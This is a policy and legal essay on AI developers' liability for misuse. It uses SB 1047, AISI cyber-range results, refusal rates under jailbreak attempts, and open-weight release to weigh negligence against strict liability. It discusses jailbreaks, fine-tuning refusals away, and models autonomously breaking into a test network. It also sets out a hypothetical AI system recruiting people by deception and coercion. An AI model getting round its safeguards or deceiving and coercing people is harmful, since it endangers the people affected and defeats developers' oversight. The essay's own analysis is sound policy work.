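On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest cyber range. Despite its name, Zero Energy represents a commercial research company. It has stronger defenses than "The Last Ones" and no planted way in.

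*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, protected by measures including a dedicated computer for administrators and software guarding individual machines. The models started on a computer connected to the network but had no login details for its Windows systems. Their goal was to take control of the research section by recovering a scrambled form of its main administrator's password. They received no instructions on how to do it.

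Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

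AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), points out that the results therefore do not show what the models do in public use. Testing without safeguards does give a clearer measure of capability, because a model that doesn't attack a network with safeguards on may be either unable to or refusing to.

The test also had limits as a measure of capability. Zorz reports that no people or AI systems were responding to intrusions, that the testers had turned off one of Windows' security features because it worked poorly in the simulation, and that the software lacked recent security updates. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most organizations' networks.

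A misconfigured router also let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. This made the range a weaker test than AISI intended, but it does not by itself explain the newer models' success, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. But AISI thought that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

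The test is strong evidence that models can break into a fairly well-protected network that nobody is actively defending, but weaker evidence that they could cause a blackout. An attacker inside a utility's office network would still have to reach the equipment that runs the grid and know how to disrupt it, and Zero Energy did not test either step.

### Real software and added tools

Some evaluators test models on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware.

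| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On a separate test of complete attacks, in which a model has to plan and to recover from its own failures, average success rose from 27 to 59 percent. GPT-6 Astra still scored zeros in the last row, so it has limits even without a defender.

A result from the consulting firm Booz Allen supports the critics. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm tested the models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, which is software that organizes a model's work, then closed the gap. Software outside the models could therefore make up for some of the apparent difference between them, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

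A weaker model with a good harness may be as dangerous as a stronger one without it, which is awkward for a law that selects models by size. But a harness cannot attack anything without a model, so the model is still part of the danger. SB 1047 also required developers to consider what their models could do once someone had given them tools.

### How developers rate their own models

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. The company first treated a model as having "High" cybersecurity capability in February 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the next level, "Critical".

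A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI based its rating on automated tests and expert assessments. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that material about those flaws had been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert assessments, it also took over a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a file. AISI thought its own results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models.

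OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra anyway, two days after announcing the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said the company had significantly strengthened its protections against misuse and against harmful actions by the model. SB 1047 would have allowed the same kind of reasoning, since it prohibited release only if an unreasonable risk remained after the developer's safeguards.

A model's safeguards and capabilities can improve together. OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The attempts worked about a fifth as often on GPT-6 Astra, but a successful one gave access to a model much more capable of cyberattacks. Neither the refusal rate nor the capability score alone is enough to determine whether the public became safer.

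OpenAI also initially limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. This partly answers the phishing argument, because a developer that can't tell the purpose of a request from its content may still know something about the person making it.

The evidence on biology is less direct. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) cites two studies that found no significant increase in people's access to the information needed for a biological attack when they had a language model as well as the internet. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

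Developers' ratings have become more cautious since then. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or similar weapon. OpenAI took a comparable precaution with ChatGPT agent that July. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model gave that much help. More recently, according to Tokenfeed, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model designed for speed, High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

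These ratings are reasons for caution, but they are weaker evidence than a completed attack on a test network. A model with the right tools can carry out a cyberattack itself, while a biological weapon still requires physical work that the ratings do not measure. The critics' argument is therefore stronger for biology than for cyberattacks.

### What a model adds to existing risks

A new model with a dangerous capability adds little danger if attackers could already do the same thing with a search engine and free software. Kapoor and colleagues call the added danger marginal risk. They compared open-weight models with closed models and older technology, but the concept applies to any release.

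They proposed six steps for answering it:

1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without the model.
3. Establish which defenses already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of the analyses incomplete. Their own preliminary analysis found that the marginal risk from open-weight models was considerable for the creation of sexual images without consent and low for the automated search for software flaws. Attackers had used automated tools to find such flaws long before language models existed, defenders could use the new tools too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious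 users had succeeded with open-weight models.

That second finding helped the critics in 2024, but it depended on Kapoor and colleagues' assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improvements in models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defense. Two years later, models that can conduct a whole attack make all of these assumptions more doubtful than the flaw-finding tools of 2024 did.

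SB 1047 tried to write marginal risk into law by excluding harms from publicly available information. The final text treated information as public only if it was available from sources "other than a covered model", so a developer could not excuse itself by showing that a competitor's covered model would have given the attacker the same answer. Without that restriction, every large developer could have avoided responsibility by pointing to the others' models.

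However, a model too small for the bill to cover still counted as a public source. Smaller models improve quickly, so the exclusion would have grown as they became able to give answers that once required a covered model. Open-weight models are also catching up. In 2025, AISI found that they were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks. It later measured a smaller gap, but did not know whether open-weight models would match the most recent advances.

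*California SB 53* (2025) changed the comparison. It excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A model can be a foundation model without reaching SB 1047's size threshold, so a small chatbot's answer does not make the information count as public. The newer wording also omits the reference to an "ordinary person", which makes it less clear whether a fact found only in specialist papers counts as accessible.

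Another gap in SB 1047's exclusion was that it covered only information. A court can check whether a library has the general facts about power grids that an attacker got from a model, but if the model carries out the attack, there may be no answer to look up. The developer would then have to argue that its model had not caused or materially enabled the harm, and the bill did not specify what the court should compare the model with. The spring draft's "hazardous capability" test was vague, but it covered actions as well as information. It was also closer to what Kapoor and colleagues meant, because it depended on how much harder the harm would be to cause without a covered model.

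The tests of 2026 only partly fill this gap, and researchers now know more about what models can do than about how much danger they add. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy show that the newer models could do something their predecessor could not, but AISI did not measure how much either Astra model would help a human attacker. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

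### The same skills in defenders' hands

Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it, so a model that helps attackers can also help defenders. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI believes the ability to attack computers is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a model is much like Ng's motor in that a developer cannot easily remove the ability to attack without making the model worse at programming.

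AI already benefits defenders substantially. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November 2026 that it was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core software the month before. *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that the British government is also trying out frontier models for its own defense.

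*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Martin reported that experts had still not seen a matching rise in the number of flaws attackers exploited. This is a good reason to doubt that every flaw AI finds becomes an attack. But on November 24, the NCSC said it had observed a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

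The details of that rise favor the critics. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked. Better basic security at the targets would stop many such attacks, and SB 1047's cost threshold would probably have excluded many of the cheap models.

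But the NCSC also said that AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. These changes add marginal risk too, even if each step was possible before. A criminal who had the skill to break into a utility but not the time may now find the attempt worthwhile.

Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders because attackers can use it more freely. O'Keefe had argued in *Jural Networks* in May 2024 that wide access to a technology can increase risk even if the technology favors defense. A patch protects only those who install it, and a utility that cannot easily shut down its equipment for an update may stay exposed for months after an attacker has used a model to find the flaw. Defensive uses are therefore a good reason to give utilities and software makers early access to a capable model, but a weaker reason to release it to everyone at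 the same time.

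## The scale of harm and who can pay for it

A person with a hammer can hurt only the people within reach. Any number of people can use the same AI model, so a utility that is slow to install patches may face many attackers at once. A model's developer, or anyone else with the weights and enough computing power, can also run thousands of copies of it simultaneously.

Models differ from hammers and cars because a single user of a capable model might do enormous damage. Cars kill far more people than any model has, and the law still mostly makes drivers pay, but those deaths are spread across a huge number of drivers. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company, the median run cost $168. At that price, someone with $200,000 could pay for almost 1,200 attempts on real networks, though many would probably fail.

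Larger possible harms make it reasonable to expect more care from a developer, even though the criminal is still responsible for the crime. Lowering the chance of a $50,000 injury by one percentage point is worth about $500. The same reduction in the chance of a $500 million loss is worth $5 million, so a developer may have to take precautions that would be absurd for a toolmaker. The criminal is also less likely to be able to pay for a larger loss.

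### An attacker who cannot pay

Suppose the grid attacker owns $200,000 and causes $500 million in damage, SB 1047's dollar threshold for a critical harm. A court could order him to pay for all of it, but he could cover only 0.04 percent. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. The threat of damages also stops growing once the harm reaches $200,000, because he can't lose more than he owns. Prison may still deter him, but it doesn't compensate his victims, and it is a weak deterrent to an attacker in a country that won't extradite him.

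Erdil (2024), in *Liability regimes for AI*, illustrates the problem with the example of a gun shop. If the shop had to pay for its customers' shootings, it could require buyers to carry insurance. Insurers would then charge dangerous buyers more or turn them away, so the shop's liability would also put pressure on buyers. Making only the shooter liable puts no such pressure on the shop, because most school shooters have little money to claim. The state could require gun owners to buy insurance, but a thief would ignore this. A shop that owed nothing would also have no reason to guard its guns against theft more carefully than another shop guards its laptops.

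A developer is in a similar position if only the attacker is liable. It will protect its model's weights as a valuable secret, but it has less financial reason to prevent harm to strangers.

The online essay *Principles for product liability with application to AI* proposes that users should pay for small amounts of damage, but that when a product lets someone do damage far beyond their net worth, its manufacturer or seller should pay for most of it. In the essay's example, the gun industry would pay for most of the damage from a shooting spree. Hildenbrand considered that plainly wrong, and Congress has blocked most suits that try to make the gun industry pay for shootings.

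A rule that toolmakers owe whatever an attacker can't pay would cover hammers too. If someone committed murder with a Stanley hammer, a court might award the victim's family several million dollars, which is more than most murderers own, and Stanley would owe the rest. An attacker's inability to pay is therefore not enough to make the toolmaker responsible. It means victims will go unpaid unless someone else pays, but taxpayers could do that. Making the developer pay requires a reason connected to the developer's own decisions.

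### The decision to release a model

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would hold developers liable because they decide whether to create the risk. Weil argues that training and releasing frontier models endangers people who have no say in the matter. Economists call this a negative externality, a cost that a business imposes on others. If developers had to pay for the harm, they would consider it when deciding what to release and how. Weil thinks this would not stop worthwhile models, because a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable.

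He prefers strict liability to negligence partly because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. Under negligence, a developer only has to adopt the established precautions, whereas under strict liability it also gains from inventing better ones because it pays for all harm.

The legislation Weil has worked on is narrower than this argument. The host of The Cognitive Revolution described proposals in Rhode Island and New York that would make developers strictly liable when an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it. The proposals would apply only if no user or intermediary intended the outcome or could reasonably have anticipated it. The grid attacker intends the blackout, so those proposals would not make the developer strictly liable for it.

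### Benefits that go to other people

The main economic objection is that developers do not capture all the benefits of their models either. Suppose a release would earn the developer $1 billion, bring other people $3 billion in benefits and cause $2 billion in expected harm. Society would gain $2 billion overall, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion and so would not release the model. With no liability, the developer would release it, but it would also do so if the expected harm were $6 billion, which would leave society $2 billion worse off.

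Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives two examples. One model teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. The other makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can send malicious software to many more computers. He finds it implausible that the developer should pay in either case merely because it released the model.

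Ramakrishnan also thinks liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* lists the COVID vaccine and SpaceX's rocket launches among innovations that received liability waivers. But vaccines and commercial rocket launches in the United States need government approval first, whereas Ramakrishnan calls the advance regulation of AI models "anemic".

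Weil proposes rewarding the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits and prizes. In the example above, a subsidy of slightly more than $1 billion would make the release worthwhile again. He considers excusing developers from paying for harm a badly targeted subsidy. He also expects liability mostly to encourage safety measures that sacrifice few benefits.

A general subsidy would not change how a developer trains its model to answer particular requests. Ramakrishnan imagines a user asking for code that could be used in an attack but probably won't be. The developer receives the subsidy whether or not the model helps, but risks paying damages only if it does, so the developer has a strong incentive to make the model refuse. Correcting this would take a subsidy for that specific kind of help, which he thinks would be very hard to administer.

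This objection to strict liability for all misuse is persuasive, but it is weaker for capabilities with few innocent uses. Ramakrishnan considers limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. That limit would exclude the email tool. He doubts that the existing rules allow it, because courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous items strictly liable for what buyers do with them. A legislature could change those rules.

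Ramakrishnan also rejects the position that developers should be free of liability for misuse. He calls it "doctrinally and normatively indefensible" and cites a post by Ng as an example. He favors negligence, the standard SB 1047 used, because courts can adjust what it requires according to the benefits at stake.

### Insurance and very large disasters

Weil suggested requiring developers to buy more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow. Insurance would compensate victims even if the developer could not pay. An insurer would also have a reason to refuse coverage to a reckless company before anything went wrong.

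Ramakrishnan thinks the risk is hard to foresee, and therefore hard to insure, because people can misuse a general-purpose model in so many ways. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and liability for AI caused harms* points out that liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's own health insurance already covers. Broad strict liability would increase this duplication, and customers would pay for it through higher prices.

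The cost of the largest disasters would exceed any developer's resources. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A developer responsible for something like the pandemic would be judgment-proof, like the attacker with $200,000. Their incentives would be similar, since neither has more to lose once the damage exceeds what they own.

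Friedman proposes that the other frontier developers should pay whatever the responsible company cannot, with riskier companies paying larger shares. This would give developers a reason to monitor one another, but it might also make a company more reckless if it expected its rivals to pay. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to require the responsible company to use up its own money first.

Weil would instead make developers pay for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and recruits 100 people through deception and coercion. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

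0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation. The developer would pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still had the money.

The punitive damages in this example are 200 times the compensation. Weil acknowledges that courts dislike such high multiples and usually require malice or recklessness. The award also depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, which is very hard to make. At 0.02 percent the developer would owe $200 million, and at 2 percent it would owe $20 billion. And if no smaller accident came before a catastrophe, courts would have no near miss to punish.

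In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability and required companies to buy insurance up to the limit, which left the public to bear the cost of any damage above it. Weil opposes this model for AI because regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for arbitrarily capable AI systems.

### A $10 million penalty and $500 million in damage

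SB 1047's penalties were small compared with the harms it addressed. For a model just over the cost threshold, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later violations, or 2 percent and 6 percent of $500 million in damage. Like Andreessen Horowitz, Weil objected to basing penalties on computing cost, which he thought was easy to measure but a poor guide to the risk to the public.

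A developer could have owed more than $10 million, because the final text of SB 1047 set no maximum for the damages that the Attorney General could seek on top of the penalty. Depending on whose losses a court let the state recover, a careless developer might have faced a claim much closer to $500 million. Punitive damages would have been harder to win, because the Civil Code section the bill cited requires proof of oppression, fraud or malice.

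It is less clear how much of this money victims would have received, because the bill sent penalties to a state law enforcement fund and did not specify what the Attorney General should do with damages.

Two other clauses would have made it harder for developers to avoid paying. One, like the March draft's rule on corporate structures, would have made related companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably organized themselves to avoid paying. The other would have voided contracts that made customers take on the developer's liability under the bill in return for access to its products. This would have ruled out some of the bargaining in Erdil's gun-shop example. A developer could not have made a startup promise to cover the developer's liability, though it could have raised its prices or bought insurance.

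### Training cost as a measure of danger

Critics also objected to using computing power to decide which models the bill covered. Midha compared computing power to the steel or electricity used to make a car, which reveals little about what the car can do. He expected better algorithms to let smaller training runs match the models of 2024, and concluded that the threshold would soon cover many small developers.

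His conclusion made some sense for the spring draft, which also covered models with comparable performance. Under the final text, a model that needed less computing power would have fallen below the threshold, so the bill was more likely to miss capable models than to burden small developers. Friedman similarly warns that rules based on a fixed size can miss dangerous models built more efficiently.

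Midha's interviewer claimed that the bill's parameters would have made an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s a national security threat. This confuses a computer's speed with the total number of operations used to train a model. A machine performing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

Midha's better question was whether the $100 million included costs such as researchers' salaries, data and earlier training runs. The final text counted only the cost of computing power, which excluded salaries and data, but it left some doubt about whether abandoned earlier runs counted.

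Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the bill would definitely miss some dangerous models. He compared its threshold to a speed limit, which can't suit every road and traffic level but lets drivers know what is legal. A rule covering any model that seemed dangerous would have left startups unsure whether it applied to them. He also doubted that state law could stop a dangerous model from spreading if someone could train it for $10,000. The bill relied partly on dangerous models remaining expensive to train.

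Calvin expected better algorithms to make training more efficient by a single-digit multiple each year. If efficiency tripled each year, training a model as capable as one that once cost $100 million would cost about $11 million after two years and less than $4 million after three. The threshold would still cover the first models to reach a new level of capability, as long as those were expensive, but cheaper models could reach the same level within a few years.

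The evidence since 2024 supports part of this worry. Open-weight models trail the best models on cyber tasks by only months. But publishing a model's weights does not make it cheap to train, so that gap does not show how many capable models would have fallen outside the bill. The cheap open-weight models used in some of the attacks in Britain in late 2026 helped criminals work faster but gave them no new abilities, so those attacks are not evidence that such models can cause the catastrophes SB 1047 addressed.

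Training cost is a better guide to who can pay for harm than to which models are dangerous. A company that spends $100 million on computing power can afford safety tests and can probably pay a substantial part of a $500 million loss. Someone who trains a dangerous model for $10,000 may be as unable to pay damages as the attacker who uses it, in which case making that person liable would do little for the victims.

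## What a developer can foresee and prevent

A developer that can pay for the damage from a blackout may still object that it could not have predicted or prevented the attack that caused it. Ng made the argument about prevention in his June letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs*. He wrote that nobody knows how to build a motor that can't cause harm, or how to keep people from adapting an AI model to harmful uses.

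As evidence, Ng cited weaknesses in models' safeguards. Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. Ng pointed out that there was no known defense against someone fine-tuning an open-weight model to undo this training. Closed models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Ng mentioned that someone known as Pliny the Prompter regularly posted new ones. He also praised Anthropic researchers for publishing a jailbreak that worked on leading models and was hard to defend against.

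Two months later, Li (2024) argued in *California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* that developers, especially "budding coders and entrepreneurs", could not possibly predict every use of their models, and that the bill would make them "pull back and act defensively". Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 1047 is a troubling development for AI governance* called it nearly impossible to predict and mitigate every potential misuse.

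### Predicting an attack and predicting a kind of attack

If a model is good at breaking into networks, its developer can expect somebody to try to use it for that, even though the developer can't know who will attack which utility or when. Li was right that no developer can list everything people will do with a model, but anticipating this kind of misuse doesn't require a complete list.

The Reason Foundation imagined terrorists using a drone navigation system to deliver weapons and a hacker using a network optimization program to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and it presented both as harms beyond a developer's control. But if a think tank can foresee such misuse, the company that built the system can too.

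SB 1047 asked developers for this more general kind of foresight. In his open letter to Li, Marcus replied that the bill did not require them to predict every use, only to adopt reasonable safeguards against specific, severe harms. The bill named those harms, which left developers much less to predict. Li's objection is stronger against the last item on the list, "other grave harms" of comparable severity, because a developer would have had to work out what that included.

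Negligence law does not require a developer to identify the attacker. According to an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, companies owe a duty of care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk.

Ng raised a harder problem in his second letter, *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, where he wrote that even leading researchers were unsure what harms models might cause and disagreed about which protections would be appropriate. If the experts don't know which harms are realistic, a developer can't be expected to know either. Ng's description was fair in 2024 and still largely holds for biological weapons, but it is less true of cyberattacks now that evaluators have watched models break into realistic test networks.

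### Preventing misuse and making it less likely

A pharmacist can check suspicious prescriptions, though some forged ones may get through. A duty of care likewise requires a company only to make harm less likely, but a motor manufacturer has few ways to do that.

The developer of a closed model has more options. Ramakrishnan lists monitoring for suspicious requests, verifying users' identities before giving them access to certain abilities, training the model to refuse, and watching for attempts to jailbreak it or fine-tune its refusals away. He calls these measures "decidedly imperfect" but thinks they provide substantial protection. He also quotes a December 2025 AISI report, which said that the best-protected models required longer and more sophisticated attacks for some kinds of request. But AISI had found weaknesses in every system it tested, so Ng is still right that there are no guarantees.

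A little arithmetic shows how far refusals go by themselves. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of OpenAI's attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made ten would have this chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

If the company closed the account after three attempts, the chance would be about 23 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent and a banned user may open another account. Even so, refusals seem to do little to stop a patient attacker unless the developer also watches for repeated attempts.

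SB 1047 allowed for imperfect safeguards. Its final text required developers to assess, in a yearly statement, the risk that following their own safety protocols would not be enough to prevent a critical harm. This assessment would have been unnecessary if the bill had required developers to guarantee prevention.

Ng's argument was stronger against the early drafts, whose "hazardous capability" test also counted abilities that appeared only after fine-tuning. Because there was no known defense against fine-tuning, the developer of a very capable open-weight model could hardly have honestly ruled out such abilities.

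### A safeguard that anyone can remove

On 80,000 Hours, Calvin described a case that tests both arguments. Suppose Meta trains a future open-weight model, which he called "Llama 7", and finds that people could very easily use it to attack critical infrastructure through previously unknown flaws. Meta trains the model to refuse such requests and publishes the weights. Someone then removes the refusals very cheaply and causes a catastrophe, and Meta says it is not responsible because its model was modified.

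Calvin thought Meta should not be able to say this, because the modification was so foreseeable. He stressed that Meta would be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care. But Meta's options for taking care are limited. Its tests have already shown what kind of attack to expect, and it knows that its safeguard won't last. Once it publishes the weights, it can't monitor users or withdraw the model. Its most important decision is therefore whether to publish the weights at all.

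This worried supporters of open-weight models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* (July 2024) concluded that Meta might be able to comply only by keeping such a model private. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), from Howard's laboratory, Answer.AI, argued that the bill as written would cover almost no large models, but that a version that did would block all large open-source model development.

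The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told the newsletter Understanding AI that if the bill stopped a release, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". The newsletter found this convincing for dangers to human survival but not for more ordinary ones. It argued that no truckmaker could certify that nobody would ever turn a truck into a bomb with fertilizer and diesel fuel, and that it would be crazy to ban trucks for that reason. A powerful model might also help defenders more than attackers, but the newsletter was unsure whether a court would count that in Meta's favor. Meta's lawyers would probably advise caution.

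The truck example is a good argument against requiring certainty, but a truck differs from Llama 7 in two ways. The truckmaker has no test results showing that its latest truck makes bombings much easier. It also has to hand over the truck for anyone to benefit, whereas Meta could let people use Llama 7 through an online service without giving them the weights.

There are also intermediate options. Ramakrishnan describes structured release, in which trusted researchers might receive the weights while the public uses the model only through the developer's service. In a staged release, organizations that run critical infrastructure could get the model early and use it to find and repair flaws in their systems before anyone else has access. With such precautions, society would lose the freedom to download and alter Llama 7 but could still use it.

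That freedom is valuable. Ramakrishnan notes that outsiders often need a model's weights to study how it works internally. Developers may also face pressure to publish. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, Ball recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, had warned prominent developers against switching from open to closed models. He imagined Meta deciding that its next model was too dangerous to publish and then worrying that the commission would penalize it for withholding the model.

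Bengio (2024), a pioneer of modern AI, replied to Li in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, which Wiener's office helped to place. He supported open source but did not consider it good in all circumstances. He gave the example of an open model that people were using to generate child pornography on a massive scale. The developer's terms forbade this, but the developer could no longer recall the model. He thought a democratic process should decide how much risk is acceptable, so that the most reckless company does not decide for everyone.

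### Attempts to make safeguards last

In his example, Calvin assumes that removing a safeguard is cheap, but better engineering could change that. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was working on safeguards for open-weight models that users could not easily undo. In August 2024, the host of The Cognitive Revolution called this work promising but early. Two years later, Ramakrishnan wrote that such research had not yet succeeded and that it was unclear whether it ever would.

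Some researchers leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported that models trained without text related to biological threats resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text and were no worse at unrelated tasks. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few dozen steps. However, the models could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool.

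This is the closest anyone has come to a motor that works in a blender but not in a bomb. It suits dangers that depend on specialized knowledge of a field such as biology. It is less promising for cyberattacks, because a model's skill at them seems to come largely from its skill at programming. Calvin's assumption still looks realistic for an attack on the power grid.

### Learned Hand's formula

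Courts can decide whether reasonable care required a precaution by comparing its burden with the harm it would have prevented. The best-known version comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision about a barge by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court.

In January 1944, two men working from a tug in New York Harbor failed to secure a row of barges properly, and the barges drifted away. One of them, the *Anna C*, ran into a tanker, whose propeller punctured the barge's hull, and sank with a cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier. If he had been aboard, he could have found the leak and called nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept the barge afloat. Judge Learned Hand ruled that the barge's owner must bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

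The owner could not have known that these two men would do a poor job that afternoon. Hand found it enough that carelessness was to be expected in a busy wartime harbor. The attendant could not have prevented the barges from drifting away, so the owner bore none of the damage from the collision. It was responsible only for neglecting a precaution that would have limited the harm. An AI developer is in a similar position, except that it would be guarding against crime instead of carelessness.

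Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out the precautions is careless if:

B < P × L

If the precautions would reduce the risk without eliminating it, P has to be the amount by which they lower the probability.

If complying with SB 1047 cost 5 percent of training, in line with the single-digit estimate Calvin gave 80,000 Hours, the precautions for a $100 million model would cost $5 million. If the possible harm is $500 million, they are worth taking when they lower its probability by more than one percentage point:

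$5 million ÷ $500 million = 0.01

Whether they do so depends on how likely the harm was to begin with and how well the precautions work.

| Chance of harm without precautions | Share of the risk removed | Expected loss avoided | Worth $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | All | $2.5 million | No |
| 2% | Half | $5 million | Break-even |
| 5% | A tenth | $2.5 million | No |
| 5% | Half | $12.5 million | Yes |

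If the original chance of a catastrophe was 0.5 percent, even perfect precautions would cost more than they saved, but at 5 percent, moderately good ones would be well worth their cost. Nobody can reliably tell these two probabilities apart. Barges drift away often enough that harbor workers have a sense of the risk, but no model has yet caused a catastrophe of this kind, and each new model differs from those before it. A developer and a prosecutor could therefore both apply the formula correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

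The size of the harm is also uncertain, since $500 million was only the bill's minimum. If the loss could reach $50 billion, the same precautions would be worthwhile if they lowered its probability by 0.01 percentage points. If precautions cost 5 percent of a $1 billion training run, or $50 million, they would have to lower the chance of a $500 million loss by ten percentage points to be worthwhile. It would be perverse to expect less care from the developers of the most expensive models, but the formula leads to that result unless those models are also more likely to cause harm or could cause more of it.

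Adding up everyone's losses in dollars is controversial. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the *California Law Review*, proposes comparing individuals' burdens and losses in pairs, starting with the person who would bear the heaviest burden and the person who faces the greatest expected loss. On this view, a blackout that costs five million households $100 each is not equivalent to one that causes the same total loss by killing people. A developer's duty would then depend more on the risk of death and less on the total dollar loss.

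The formula also applies to Llama 7. Suppose keeping its weights private would deprive Meta and everyone else of $200 million in benefits. To justify that loss, secrecy would have to lower the chance of a $500 million attack by 40 percentage points, which is implausible. For a $50 billion attack, a reduction of 0.4 percentage points would be enough. So supporters of open-weight models can be right about releases that risk an ordinary cyberattack while Calvin is right about a model that could cripple a country's infrastructure.

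This argument assumes that a court would count benefits to people other than Meta, which Ramakrishnan considers a strength of negligence law. SB 1047 prohibited only "unreasonable" risks, so Meta could have made the argument, but the bill did not specify how much weight the benefits should have.

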